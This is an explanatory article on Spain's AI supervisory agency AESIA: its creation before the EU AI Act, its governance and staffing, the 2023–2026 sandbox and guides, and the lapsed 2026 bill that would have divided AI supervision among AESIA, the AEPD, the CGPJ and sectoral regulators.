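# Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) and its bill to enforce the EU AI Act

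## What is AESIA, and in what sense was it the first?

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is Spain's state agency for supervising artificial intelligence, based in A Coruña, Galicia. Its statute took effect on 3 September 2023, eleven months before the law it exists to enforce, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), entered into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, but each state has to name its own supervisors and set penalties. Spain's government approved a bill to do both on 26 May 2026. It was an organic bill, which needs an absolute majority in Congress, and it lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October 2026. AESIA therefore works without a formal appointment under the AI Act.

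### The AI Act's tiers and timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside check, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Article 50 imposes lighter transparency duties on systems such as chatbots and image generators. Most other AI carries few obligations. General-purpose models, which underlie many of these systems, have their own rules, enforced by the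 European Commission's AI Office.

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, leaves the timetable as follows:

| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| National authorities (Article 70) | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
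| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Two new Article 5 bans | none | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national sandbox for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

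The new bans cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law firm COBALT warned companies not to read the postponement as a general pause, since the transparency duties started on time. In the recitals, the EU's legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities as reasons for the delay, and Spain was one of the states that were late in establishing theirs.

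The same amendment expanded the range of AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. It now includes most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, as well as AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would not normally supervise the maker of a chatbot in either category, but it could still supervise an outside company that uses the chatbot at work.

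The authorities described in Article 70 handle everything else. Each member state needs at least one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects systems on the market or in use. One body may do both jobs. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a market surveillance authority can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. It must also accept complaints from any person with grounds to suspect an infringement. One market surveillance authority in each country is the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states.

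Article 70 also requires the authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", according to the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 70*. They need enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. Each state must review those resources every year and report on them to the Commission every two years, with the first report due on 2 August 2025. States also had to name their authorities by that date, and the Commission may open infringement proceedings against any state that missed the deadline.

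### How Spain created the agency

Spain began work on AESIA while the AI Act was still a proposal. The budget law for 2022, Law 22/2021 of 28 December 2021, authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency. ESMARTCITY (2022), a Spanish trade news site, reported that the budget included 5 million euros to start the agency and that Spain wanted to become the first EU country with such an authority.

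The government began choosing a city for the agency before the agency legally existed. The Council of Ministers opened the selection procedure on 13 September 2022, according to *Orden PCM/946/2022, de 3 de octubre* (2022), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE. Sixteen candidates applied. On 5 December the ministers chose A Coruña, after a unanimous vote by the consultative commission that assessed the bids. At the same meeting they chose Seville as the seat of the new Spanish space agency. The two contests drew 37 bids from 14 of Spain's 17 autonomous communities, and 92 companies and other organisations supported A Coruña's bid, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022). The reasons ESMARTCITY reported for choosing A Coruña concerned regional policy as much as AI. The government wanted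 to spread the public sector beyond the capital and counter depopulation. It also valued the international projects of Galician university research centres and the prospect of attracting researchers from Galicia and northern Portugal.

Law 28/2022 of 21 December, a law to promote start-ups, followed the choice of seat by sixteen days. Its seventh additional provision deals with the agency, but official texts differ on what that provision did. According to BOE's *Orden TDF/774/2025, de 11 de julio* (2025), a ministerial order on the agency's delegated powers, the start-up law itself created AESIA as a public body with powers to inspect and sanction. AESIA's *Normativa de aplicación* gives the same account. But Royal Decree 729/2023 of 22 August 2023 treats the provision as an authorisation and creates the agency in its own first paragraph. AESIA was therefore created in either December 2022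 or September 2023, depending on which text one follows, and both dates precede the AI Act.

The decree containing the agency's statute appeared in the gazette on 2 September and took effect the next day, as the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023) notes. The government had put it through an urgent procedure. According to the preamble to BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), Spain created the agency before the AI Act was adopted because the Commission's proposal obliged each state to select a "national supervisory authority", and Spain wanted to be ready. The final AI Act replaced that authority with the notifying and market surveillance authorities of Article 70, which each state must designate.

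### Legal form and functions

AESIA is a state agency (*agencia estatal*), a public body with its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy. It has all the administrative powers it needs except expropriation. It is attached to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service (in 2023, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation) through the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. A four-year management contract, which the digital and finance ministries approve by joint order, sets its objectives, maximum staff and funding.

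Under Article 4 of the statute, the agency advises and trains public and private bodies and raises awareness among them. It also inspects, checks and sanctions where European law gives it those functions. Whether that wording is enough for it to impose a fine today is a separate legal question. The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their existing powers over medical products, and the labour ministry and its inspectorate keep theirs over employment relations.

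AESIA's work leans more towards promotion than supervision. Article 10 lists twelve competences, and supervision with sanctions comes eleventh. The earlier ones include test environments for innovative systems, a voluntary certification scheme for private companies, support for energy-efficient AI and for AI free of gender bias, training, and stimulation of the AI market. This order made some sense in 2023 because there were no binding European rules to supervise. The preamble describes the agency's first role as voluntary supervision through quality seals.

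The statute did give the agency some power in the meantime, at least on paper. One department may examine AI systems in public administrations on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether they may start or continue. Its reports were to be non-binding for private companies until the future AI rules took effect.

### Who governs it, and who appoints whom

The president of AESIA is whoever holds the office of Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. No separate appointment takes place. The president chairs the Governing Council (*Consejo Rector*), which has eight other seats:

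- four for the digital ministry
- one for the finance ministry
- one for the industry ministry
- one for an AI expert, whom two government advisory bodies propose jointly
- one for the agency's own director.

The digital minister appoints the members. Ministries hold six of the eight seats, and the president also belongs to the government's administration, so the government has seven of the nine votes. The digital ministry's four representatives and the president can win a vote without the other members, because they hold five of the nine votes and the council decides by majority. The president has the casting vote in a tie.

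The council's membership has stayed close to this. When the digital ministry announced the first council in December 2023, the president was Carme Artigas, then Secretary of State, and the expert was Nuria Oliver, director of the research foundation ELLIS Alicante. ESMARTCITY listed six officials alongside them, including the head of computing for the social security system, under the inclusion ministry. For the council's meeting in February 2025, ESMARTCITY (2025) again listed six ministry representatives and one AI expert.

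The council appoints and dismisses the director, who has the rank of director-general, but only on the president's proposal. It appoints the other senior managers, who must be career civil servants of the highest grade, on the director's proposal. The director runs the agency day to day, reports to the president and must follow the digital ministry's guidelines. The statute also provides for "technical independence" and full autonomy in exercising the agency's powers. It is hard to see how the director can be bound by the ministry's guidelines and still have full autonomy, and the agency's independence later became a point of dispute over the bill.

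A control committee checks the agency's finances and its performance under the management contract. Its three members come from the Governing Council, on the president's proposal, and may not hold management duties in the agency. They report to the council at least once every six months. This control is internal, since the committee's members sit on the council they report to, but the agency also sends its annual accounts to Spain's Court of Auditors and an activity report to parliament.

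Three units answer to the director. The first runs test environments and assesses AI in public administrations. The second handles certification, supervision, the study of trends, and training. The third, the General Secretariat, manages staff, budget, legal affairs and general services. In a penalty case, the supervision department would investigate, the legal division in the General Secretariat would assess the file, and the director would decide.

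### First in what sense?

In 2022 the government announced that it aimed to have the first authority of its type in the EU. The claim holds up well for dedicated agencies. *Preparing for enforcement*, a May 2025 survey by the law firm Clyde & Co, listed Spain's new agency alongside one that Poland was still planning and several countries that had announced nothing. Most governments never intended to create a dedicated agency. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, from Ireland's ADAPT research centre, classed 67% of the jurisdictions it mapped as "federated", meaning that they spread the powers over existing regulators. It classed 26.7% as centralised, with Spain as the most prominent example. Even in that group, Belgium relies on its telecoms regulator and the Netherlands on its data protection authority, both much older than the AI Act.

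Spain is behind, however, in legally designating its authorities under the AI Act. The academic survey *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Ireland published its designations on 25 July 2025, eight days early, according to gov.ie's *SI No 366 of 2025 European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025). They covered the notifying authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the single point of contact. Ireland relied on existing bodies. Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* shows the enterprise minister in the central role, with extra duties for existing regulators in fields such as finance.

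Italy missed the deadline by seven weeks. Its Law 132 of 23 September 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority, according to *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* by CMS, another law firm. Spain and Germany still had only draft laws when CMS made its comparison. CMS reports that member states had by then notified the Commission of some 2,000 authorities, but a government can notify the Commission of a body that national law has not yet appointed.

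The Commission's list of single points of contact shows that distinction. In spring 2026, it named bodies for only eight of the 27 member states. Those for Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Cyprus appeared without qualification. AESIA and the bodies for Luxembourg and Slovenia had an asterisk, which marked a national decision "still pending final adoption". In Spain's case, that decision was the bill that lapsed in October.

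In May 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) presented the new law as designating Spain's notifying and market surveillance authorities, with AESIA as the main authority for systems outside product legislation. The Spanish government has not relied on the argument that AESIA was already designated by its 2023 statute, which makes it responsible for supervising AI systems within the state's competence and adds any further function that European AI law may bring. That general mandate also could not settle how AESIA was to share the work with the data protection authority and the judges' governing body, which the same announcement named as supervisors in their own fields.

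## What has AESIA done so far, and with what staff?

AESIA had a statute for nine months before it had a director. The digital ministry opened the selection on 8 April 2024 and received 106 applications, and a committee of experts advised the agency's president on the choice. On 12 June the Governing Council appointed Ignasi Belda, whose career had been in AI, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024). The agency's first tasks were to hire AI specialists, create a sandbox, evaluate the state's ALIA family of AI models, and start a programme for young recruits, according to La Moncloa's *AESIA*, a set of slides on the website of the prime minister's office.

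The first employees worked from home. In February 2025 they moved into the Casa de Veeduría, a building in the centre of A Coruña, and the council met in the city for the first time on 14 February. AESIA (2025) described the Casa de Veeduría's first floor as a temporary seat while builders renovated La Terraza, the agency's official home. By the end of September 2026 the agency was receiving visitors in La Terraza.

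Belda stayed for about a year and a half. BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) records that the council approved his departure on 18 December 2025, at his own request and with effect from 6 January 2026. It gives no further reason. A second BOE resolution, also dated 24 December, appointed Alberto Gago director from 7 January. AESIA (2025) presented the change as the start of "a new era".

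Gago came from the ministry. After eight years at the European Commission, he spent four years advising the Secretary of State for Digitalisation, helping to design the sandbox and set up AESIA. He then headed the ministry's Spain Digital 2030 office, which supported the companies in the sandbox. Neither the gazette nor AESIA's announcement mentions an open competition like the one Belda won. Gago knew the agency's work well, but he moved directly from the secretariat whose head presides over the agency and proposes its director.

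### Planned and actual staff

AESIA's start-up plan, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024, revised in August), contains the most detailed official figures. They are estimates, not accounts, and the spending figures cover only 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Planned posts | Planned spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | €1.45 million (€0.60 million on staff) | no director; ministry announced the first council in December |
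| 2024 | 41 | €5.00 million (€2.51 million on staff) | director from June; hiring still under way in September |
| 2025 | 41 | no estimate | office work in A Coruña from February |
| 2026 | 41 | no estimate | forecast of 55 staff in the first quarter |

The agency fell behind this plan from the start. The council was supposed to hold its first meeting within 15 days of the statute taking effect and appoint the director then. A notice from BOE (2024) shows that Belda was still filling posts in the General Secretariat in September 2024, when all 41 people were due to join within months. Because many of the first employees would have to leave posts elsewhere and move to A Coruña, the plan called for incentives and set aside about €281,000 for relocation in 2024.

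In December 2025, AESIA expected to have 55 employees in the following quarter, a third more than the planned 41. The plan had allowed for a larger staff if the agency gained new powers.

Headcount is also a poor guide to how many people can inspect AI systems. Of the 41 planned posts, 17 were on the administrative side, in the General Secretariat and its divisions. The department for certification, trends, coordination and training, which also handles supervision under the statute, had eight, including its head and a secretary. The 2023 state budget included €5 million for AI supervision, and the 2024 plan adds up to the same amount. The plan's largest item apart from pay was €1.17 million for studies and technical work.

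### How the sandbox worked

The Secretariat of State ran Spain's first AI sandbox, and AESIA only collaborated in it. BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), dated 8 November, set the rules. The sandbox was meant to find out how companies could meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements and to turn that experience into guides for everyone else.

Companies and public bodies could apply with an AI system they offered under their own name. They had to be resident or permanently established in Spain, or belong to a group with a Spanish lead member. A deployer could take part only with the system's provider. The decree admitted high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) if they were on the market or close to it. It excluded military systems and practices the EU planned to ban, such as social scoring.

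The ministry judged applications on criteria such as innovation, social impact, transparency and maturity. It gave credit to start-ups and smaller firms and looked for a mix of high-risk uses. Under the decree, each participant then had to take these steps:

1. Agree a plan with the ministry that set out which requirements to work on.
2. Adapt the system. The requirements were risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, transparency, instructions for use, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity.
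3. Report on how the changes affected the gender gap.
4. Assess its own compliance and send the ministry the documents.
5. Defend that assessment before the ministry. If the documents fell short, the participant had three months to correct the problems or leave the trial.
6. Monitor the system in use, following a written plan.

Participants received no payment. The ministry could give them draft technical guides and individual advice. It had to provide a mailbox for questions and hold regular meetings, normally once a month. Participants gave feedback on the draft guides so that the ministry could improve them before publication.

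The decree's chapter on guarantees and liability does not protect sandbox participants from penalties. They still had to comply with data protection law and pass any product checks that applied to them. They were liable for damage they caused through a breach, negligence or intent. If a serious incident involved a system under sectoral law, the ministry had to pass the report to the relevant authority. An exemption from AI Act fines would have made little difference, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The benefit for companies was advice. Even a successful self-assessment had no legal effect outside the sandbox, so it could not replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act or product law requires.

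### Twelve systems, eleven finishers

More than a year passed between the decree and the first call for applications, on 20 December 2024. The ministry received 44 applications by the deadline of 30 January 2025. On 3 April it provisionally chose 12 systems, all of them high-risk, which the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) lists by sector:

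| Sector | Systems |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena's credit scoring from bank transactions; transcription of emergency calls for Galicia's 112 centre |
| Biometrics | Veridas's age check for vending machines; Herta's facial recognition for crowds |
| Employment | InfoJobs' ranking of job applicants; Shakers' matching of freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion's monitoring of transport sites; Loradix's cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution |
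| Machinery | Airbus's assistant for questions about operating instructions, which uses Google's Gemini |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain's platform for sleep problems; Tucuvi's automated calls to monitor patients |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes' assessment of metabolic disease risk |

The InfoJobs system shows what the process involved. Its provider, Adevinta, ranks applicants by how well their CVs fit the requirements of a job advert. After admission in April 2025, Adevinta was to receive training on the AI Act's obligations, then analyse and adapt the system. The decree would have required it to check the quality of any training data, keep automatic logs and give recruiters enough information to interpret and oversee the ranking. Adevinta would then have had to assess the result and defend it before the ministry.

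The ministry does not appear to have published what Adevinta changed or whether the system passed. Confidentiality is one likely reason. The decree allowed the ministry to use participants' information in guides only in anonymous form, and required it to get a company's consent before presenting that company's practices as an example.

The trial ended with a ceremony on 12 June 2026, at which 11 systems received diplomas. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) does not name the system that failed to finish or explain why. It describes three phases: training and advice, analysis and adaptation of the systems, and support with compliance. These do not include the decree's last step, monitoring systems in use.

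### The guides and the value of the results

The main published result is a set of 16 guides. The digital minister, Óscar López, announced them on 11 December 2025 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública), six months before the closing ceremony. AESIA (2025) described them as the product of the sandbox and offered them to any company that develops, sells or uses AI. The law firm ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025) explains that they fall into introductory, technical and self-assessment guides and cover subjects such as risk management and data governance.

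AESIA's second guide, *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, explains the law through hypothetical high-risk systems. The examples make the rules easier to follow, but they don't show how the 12 real systems performed. The guides are non-binding, as Valín notes in *New AESIA guidelines to support compliance with the AI Act*, and the ministry intends them as a practical reference until the EU's technical standards are ready. The December 2025 versions predate the EU's July 2026 amendment, so companies need to check current deadlines elsewhere.

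The decree was based on a draft of the AI Act, the Council of the EU's position of 25 November 2022, which the EU's legislators later changed. Had the trial started at once, companies would have adapted their systems to that draft. The delay largely solved this problem. By the time of the call, the AI Act was in force, and ECIJA (2024) described the sandbox as help with complying with the final regulation. The core requirements also remained after the negotiations, and the decree's list closely matches the high-risk obligations in La Moncloa's slides from June 2024. The decree's age therefore does not make the guides obsolete. The trial offers much less evidence on general-purpose and foundation models, which the decree allowed but the ministry did not select as such.

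The sandbox's method limits the results more than the choice of text does. AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos*, the sixteenth guide, calls the sandbox a "theoretical" test environment centred on training, support and advice. At the closing ceremony the Secretary of State, María González Veracruz, told participants they had made it "much more than a theoretical exercise". The companies brought real systems. Under the decree, the ministry could ask for specific tests but judged compliance mainly from the companies' documents and presentations. Without published results for each system, outsiders cannot tell how hard the requirements were to meet, what compliance cost or whether the systems became safer.

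When the government approved the bill in May 2026, it called the sandbox a "satisfactory" experience (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026). A representative of the Commission's AI Office praised the initiative at the ceremony. Neither judgement is independent, since the ministry ran the trial and the Commission collaborated in it. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, examined the draft decree from outside, but before any company had taken part. There appears to be no independent assessment of the results.

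At the ceremony, AESIA announced more guides and new sandbox calls under the bill. The bill has since failed, so AESIA no longer has the legal basis it planned to use for those calls.

### Enquiries, companies and foreign delegations

Outside the sandbox, AESIA has mostly given advice. By December 2025 its channel for citizens had received more than 500 enquiries about the proper use of AI, and the agency had taken part in some 20 EU working groups. It also ran a Christmas campaign about AI in toys. The agency's summary of Belda's term lists no inspections, corrective orders or fines, and AESIA does not appear to have announced any since. The summary also omits the evaluation of ALIA and the programme for young recruits that the government had planned in June 2024.

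Under Gago, the agency has presented itself as a partner for business. In October 2026 he argued that regulation should become a competitive advantage, not a barrier to innovation, according to *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026) on the Galician technology site Código Cero. A month earlier he rejected the idea that AI was out of control, according to La Región's *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada”* (2026). He said that a human always decides whether to deploy a system, but he also called for more transparency and said developers must accept the consequences if their systems violate fundamental rights or harm health.

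In September 2026 AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña and advised them on applying the AI Act. The visits were part of a project under the Commission's Technical Support Instrument, a programme that helps member states carry out reforms. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) reports that the Commission chose the project from more than 300 proposals. The delegations studied Spain's model of supervision and its support for companies. The project is titled *Improving the implementation of the AI Act in Poland, Lithuania and Spain*, so Spain was meant to benefit too. Lithuania, unlike Spain, had already formally appointed its single point of contact.

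## Who would supervise which AI systems under Spain's bill?

Spain's 2026 bill would have divided AI supervision among many authorities, most of which already existed. AESIA would have had the broadest remit, including AI used in hiring and education and any systems the bill did not assign elsewhere. The AEPD (Agencia Española de Protección de Datos), Spain's data protection authority, would have supervised AI used for border control and most biometric identification. The CGPJ (Consejo General del Poder Judicial), the governing body of Spain's judges, would have supervised AI used in policing and the courts. Financial and product regulators would have supervised AI in their own sectors.

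### How the bill reached Congress and lapsed

The government approved the draft on 11 March 2025 and announced an urgent procedure, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. The public had until 26 March to comment, ESMARTCITY (2025) reported. Despite the urgent procedure, the cabinet didn't approve the final text until 26 May 2026, more than 14 months after the draft. On 8 June, Congress's governing board sent the bill to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. Parliament's official bulletin published the text on 12 June as the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

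In August, Congress's documentation service was still preparing background material for the committee. Its dossier (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) noted that Germany had adopted its own implementing law on 28 July. Spain's bill made no further progress and lapsed with other pending legislation when Royal Decree 806/2026 dissolved parliament in October.

Spain voted on 29 November, and the new Congress must meet by 24 December. The bill does not revive automatically. A caretaker government cannot submit bills, so a new government would have to approve the text again, unless a parliamentary group introduced it first.

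An earlier version of the bill, which the AEPD's lawyers reviewed in 2026, was an ordinary law. The final version gave organic status to only three provisions. Two set penalties for police misuse of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. The third amended the electoral law to give AESIA a role in elections. The Spanish constitution reserves the electoral system and the development of fundamental rights for organic laws, which explains the change.

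Those three provisions meant that the whole bill needed the votes of 176 of the 350 members of Congress in a final vote. Congress could have passed the rest, including almost all the designations of authorities, by simple majority. The dissolution ended the bill before the final vote.

### Who would supervise what

The table lists the main designations in Articles 4 to 6 of the 2026 bill, together with the election clause. The last column shows the plan in the 2025 draft, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*.

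| AI systems or task | 2026 bill | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of contact | AESIA | AESIA |
| Notifying authority for Annex III systems | Directorate-General for AI, in the digital ministry | same |
| Hiring and work, education, critical infrastructure, public benefits, emergency calls | AESIA | AESIA |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | AESIA | AESIA |
| Cases the law does not mention | AESIA, unless the cabinet chooses another body | a body chosen by the Secretary of State |
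| Influencing votes in elections and referendums | AESIA, once its legal form has changed | Central Electoral Board |
| Remote biometric identification, and sorting people by biometric traits, outside policing, courts and elections | AEPD and regional data protection authorities | AESIA, except at borders |
| Migration, asylum and border control | AEPD and regional data protection authorities | same |
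| Policing, including biometrics | CGPJ | AEPD and regional data protection authorities |
| Courts | CGPJ | the CGPJ's data protection directorate |
| Credit scoring by financial firms | Bank of Spain or the CNMV, the securities regulator | same |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | same |
| Regulated products such as machinery, toys and medical devices | existing product authorities, but AESIA for radio equipment | existing product authorities |

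The bill's preamble justifies this decentralised model by citing the variety of AI systems and the expertise needed to inspect them. Existing notifying authorities would have kept their role for regulated products. The bill did not cover the authorities for vehicles, aircraft and other products in section B of Annex I, which follow their own sectoral rules.

The bill divided the Article 5 bans among the same three bodies. AESIA would have enforced the bans on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in education. The AEPD would have enforced those on the mass scraping of facial images and on systems that infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data. The CGPJ would have enforced those on live facial recognition by police in public places and on crime prediction based only on a person's profile. The bill did not assign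 the two bans that the EU added in July 2026, so AESIA would have enforced them by default.

### Three examples

AESIA would have supervised companies that use AI to screen CVs. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, the government's slides on the bill, gives the example of an algorithm that penalises women because it learned from biased past hiring. A rejected applicant could have complained to AESIA, which could have inspected the tool and ordered the provider or the employer to correct it. The labour inspectorate would have kept its powers, and workers' representatives would have kept their existing right to information about algorithms that affect working conditions. The AEPD would still have enforced data protection law for applicants' personal data.

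The Bank of Spain would have supervised a bank's credit-scoring system, provided the system was directly related to the financial services the central bank supervises. If the lender fell under the CNMV's supervision instead, the CNMV would have been responsible. If neither body supervised the company, responsibility would have defaulted to AESIA. One bank could therefore have answered to the Bank of Spain for its credit scores, AESIA for its hiring software and customer chatbot, and the insurance directorate if it also used AI to price life insurance.

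The supervisor of a biometric system at a border crossing would have depended on the system's purpose. The AEPD would have supervised cameras that pick out individuals in a crowd for migration control. If the police used the same cameras to find a suspect, the CGPJ would have supervised them. A gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their passport would not have counted as high-risk biometric identification.

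The AEPD would also have had a certifying role at the border. When immigration authorities plan to use a high-risk biometric system that needs an outside assessment, the AI Act makes the market surveillance authority the certifying body. The AEPD could therefore have certified a system and later inspected it.

### What changed between the two versions

The most controversial change concerned who would supervise AI designed to influence how people vote. The 2025 draft assigned this to the Central Electoral Board, which already oversees elections and is made up mostly of Supreme Court judges. The 2026 bill moved it to AESIA, whose president is a Secretary of State, and also put AESIA in charge of supervising biometric identification in elections. The bill excluded tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

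Supervision of police AI moved from the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) to the General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ). On 31 October 2024, the CGPJ had asked to supervise AI that could affect the administration of justice, in order to protect judicial independence (BOE, 2026). The 2025 draft let it supervise AI used by the courts, and the 2026 bill added AI used by the police. AEPD (2026) had questioned its own role over crime-related systems, because the CGPJ and the public prosecutor already supervise some of the data processing in criminal justice. The final bill resolved that doubt by making the CGPJ responsible for products and police practices far beyond its work with judges.

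The 2026 bill also dropped a procedure for police use of live facial recognition. Under the 2025 draft, administrative courts would have decided within 48 hours whether to authorise each use. The AEPD noticed that the version it reviewed punished unauthorised use but provided no way to obtain authorisation, and the final text had the same gap. Under the AI Act, police may use the technology only if national law expressly allows it, so the bill would not have let them use it.

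### Complaints and coordination

Anyone who suspected a breach of the AI Act could have complained through a single window at AESIA, without having to work out which supervisor was responsible. AESIA would have had 10 working days to forward the complaint to the right authority. That authority could then have asked for more information, inspected the system, required corrections, started penalty proceedings or closed the case with reasons. Complainants would not have become parties to any penalty case, and the bill set no deadline for the authority to respond to them.

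A joint commission would have brought together the market surveillance authorities, including the regional ones. AESIA would have chaired it and run its secretariat. The Secretariat of State for Security would also have attended for matters such as terrorism or critical infrastructure. Jove Villares (2025) examined where the authorities' powers were likely to overlap under the 2025 draft, and how the regions could take part in supervision.

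The bill gave AESIA little power to arbitrate, although the government's slides call it the "arbiter" of the system. The commission's decisions would not have bound the CGPJ or authorities with independent status, such as the AEPD. The commission was to seek consensus with the others. An authority whose decision could affect another's powers had to request a report from it. The report was due within 10 working days, but the bill did not make it binding.

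The 2025 draft gave AESIA stronger coordinating powers than the 2026 bill. The draft allowed it to adopt measures itself after a serious incident, whereas the bill allowed it only to propose, promote or coordinate them. The draft also required the other supervisors to report to AESIA every year on their staff and money. The bill instead had them report to the Commission every two years, through AESIA. These changes better protected the other authorities' independence but left nobody to settle disagreements between them.

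If a product regulator told AESIA that it lacked the staff, money or technical means to supervise AI, AESIA would have had to take over until the regulator was ready. Other supervisors could have signed agreements with AESIA for technical help.

The government's impact assessment for the earlier 2026 version of the bill predicted no effect on the budget, partly because AESIA already had staff who could do the most technical work for other authorities. The AEPD objected that providing no extra money would breach the AI Act's requirement for adequate resources, since supervisors would also have to handle complaints, incidents and product withdrawals. It had earlier estimated that it would need €3 million for a new AI unit with 31 posts and seven support posts. It estimated that the extra duties in the 2026 version would require another seven posts and €450,000.

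The AEPD's objection looks well founded, since AESIA had planned only a small supervision department. The final bill included a promise of adequate resources for a reformed AESIA but no similar promise for the AEPD.

### A new sandbox and new duties for central government

The bill would have made AESIA responsible for the national sandbox that the AI Act requires, replacing the ministry's 2023 scheme. Other AI authorities could have opened additional sandboxes within their own fields. According to the preamble, only authorities could run sandboxes so that companies would receive legal guidance from the bodies that would later supervise them. Each authority would have had to prove it had enough resources and publish annual reports. Those reports could have filled the gap left by the first sandbox, whose results were not published.

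Central government and other state bodies would have had to publish information about the AI they used. An inventory would have covered systems involved in electronic administrative procedures and listed at least the provider, the deployer and the type of system. The bill exempted systems for defence, national security, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and detecting benefit fraud, as well as systems still under development. It left later regulations to specify who would run the inventory. The bill did not impose this duty on regional and local governments, out of respect for their power to organise themselves.

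Each state body would also have appointed an AI delegate from its permanent staff to develop internal policies and advise on assessments of discrimination and fundamental rights. According to the government's slides, delegates would have helped ministries start new AI projects. The same person could therefore have promoted a project and advised on whether it complied with the law.

The bill would have given tax systems stronger protection from disclosure by barring the tax authorities from revealing AI used against fraud to taxpayers or to "bodies outside the application of taxes". AEDAF, an association of tax advisers, argued that this could shut out the courts, the AEPD and AESIA. Its members represent taxpayers in disputes with the tax authorities, so it has an interest in the matter, but the bill's wording supports its concern. EU law would override the ban where the AI Act gives a supervisor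 access to a system, though an inspector might have had to go to court to establish that.

### Was AESIA independent enough?

Article 74(8) of the AI Act sets a higher standard of independence for supervisors of high-risk AI in policing, migration, courts and elections, including biometrics in those areas. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or meet the same conditions of independence. Its members must be free from outside instructions and have fixed terms, and the state must appoint them through a transparent procedure.

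AESIA does not meet that standard, because the digital ministry controls its Governing Council and sets guidelines for its director. *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*, by Artero Muñoz, Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez and Mairal Medina, identifies Ruiz de Toledo as both a council member and the deputy director-general for grants in the Secretariat of State. The director decides individual penalties, and council members have no say in them but can vote to dismiss the director.

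The bill avoided most of the problem by having the AEPD and the CGPJ supervise AI used in policing, at borders and in courts. But a government has an obvious interest in how a regulator treats campaign technology, and the bill would have made a body with a government majority the supervisor of AI used in elections, in place of an electoral board made up mostly of judges.

Within six months of the law taking effect, the government was to start legislation to change AESIA's legal form. The new AESIA would be fully independent and take no outside instructions, and its managers would serve fixed terms and could be dismissed only on limited grounds. AESIA's election powers would have begun only when that legislation took effect, which implied that its current form was unsuitable for supervising elections.

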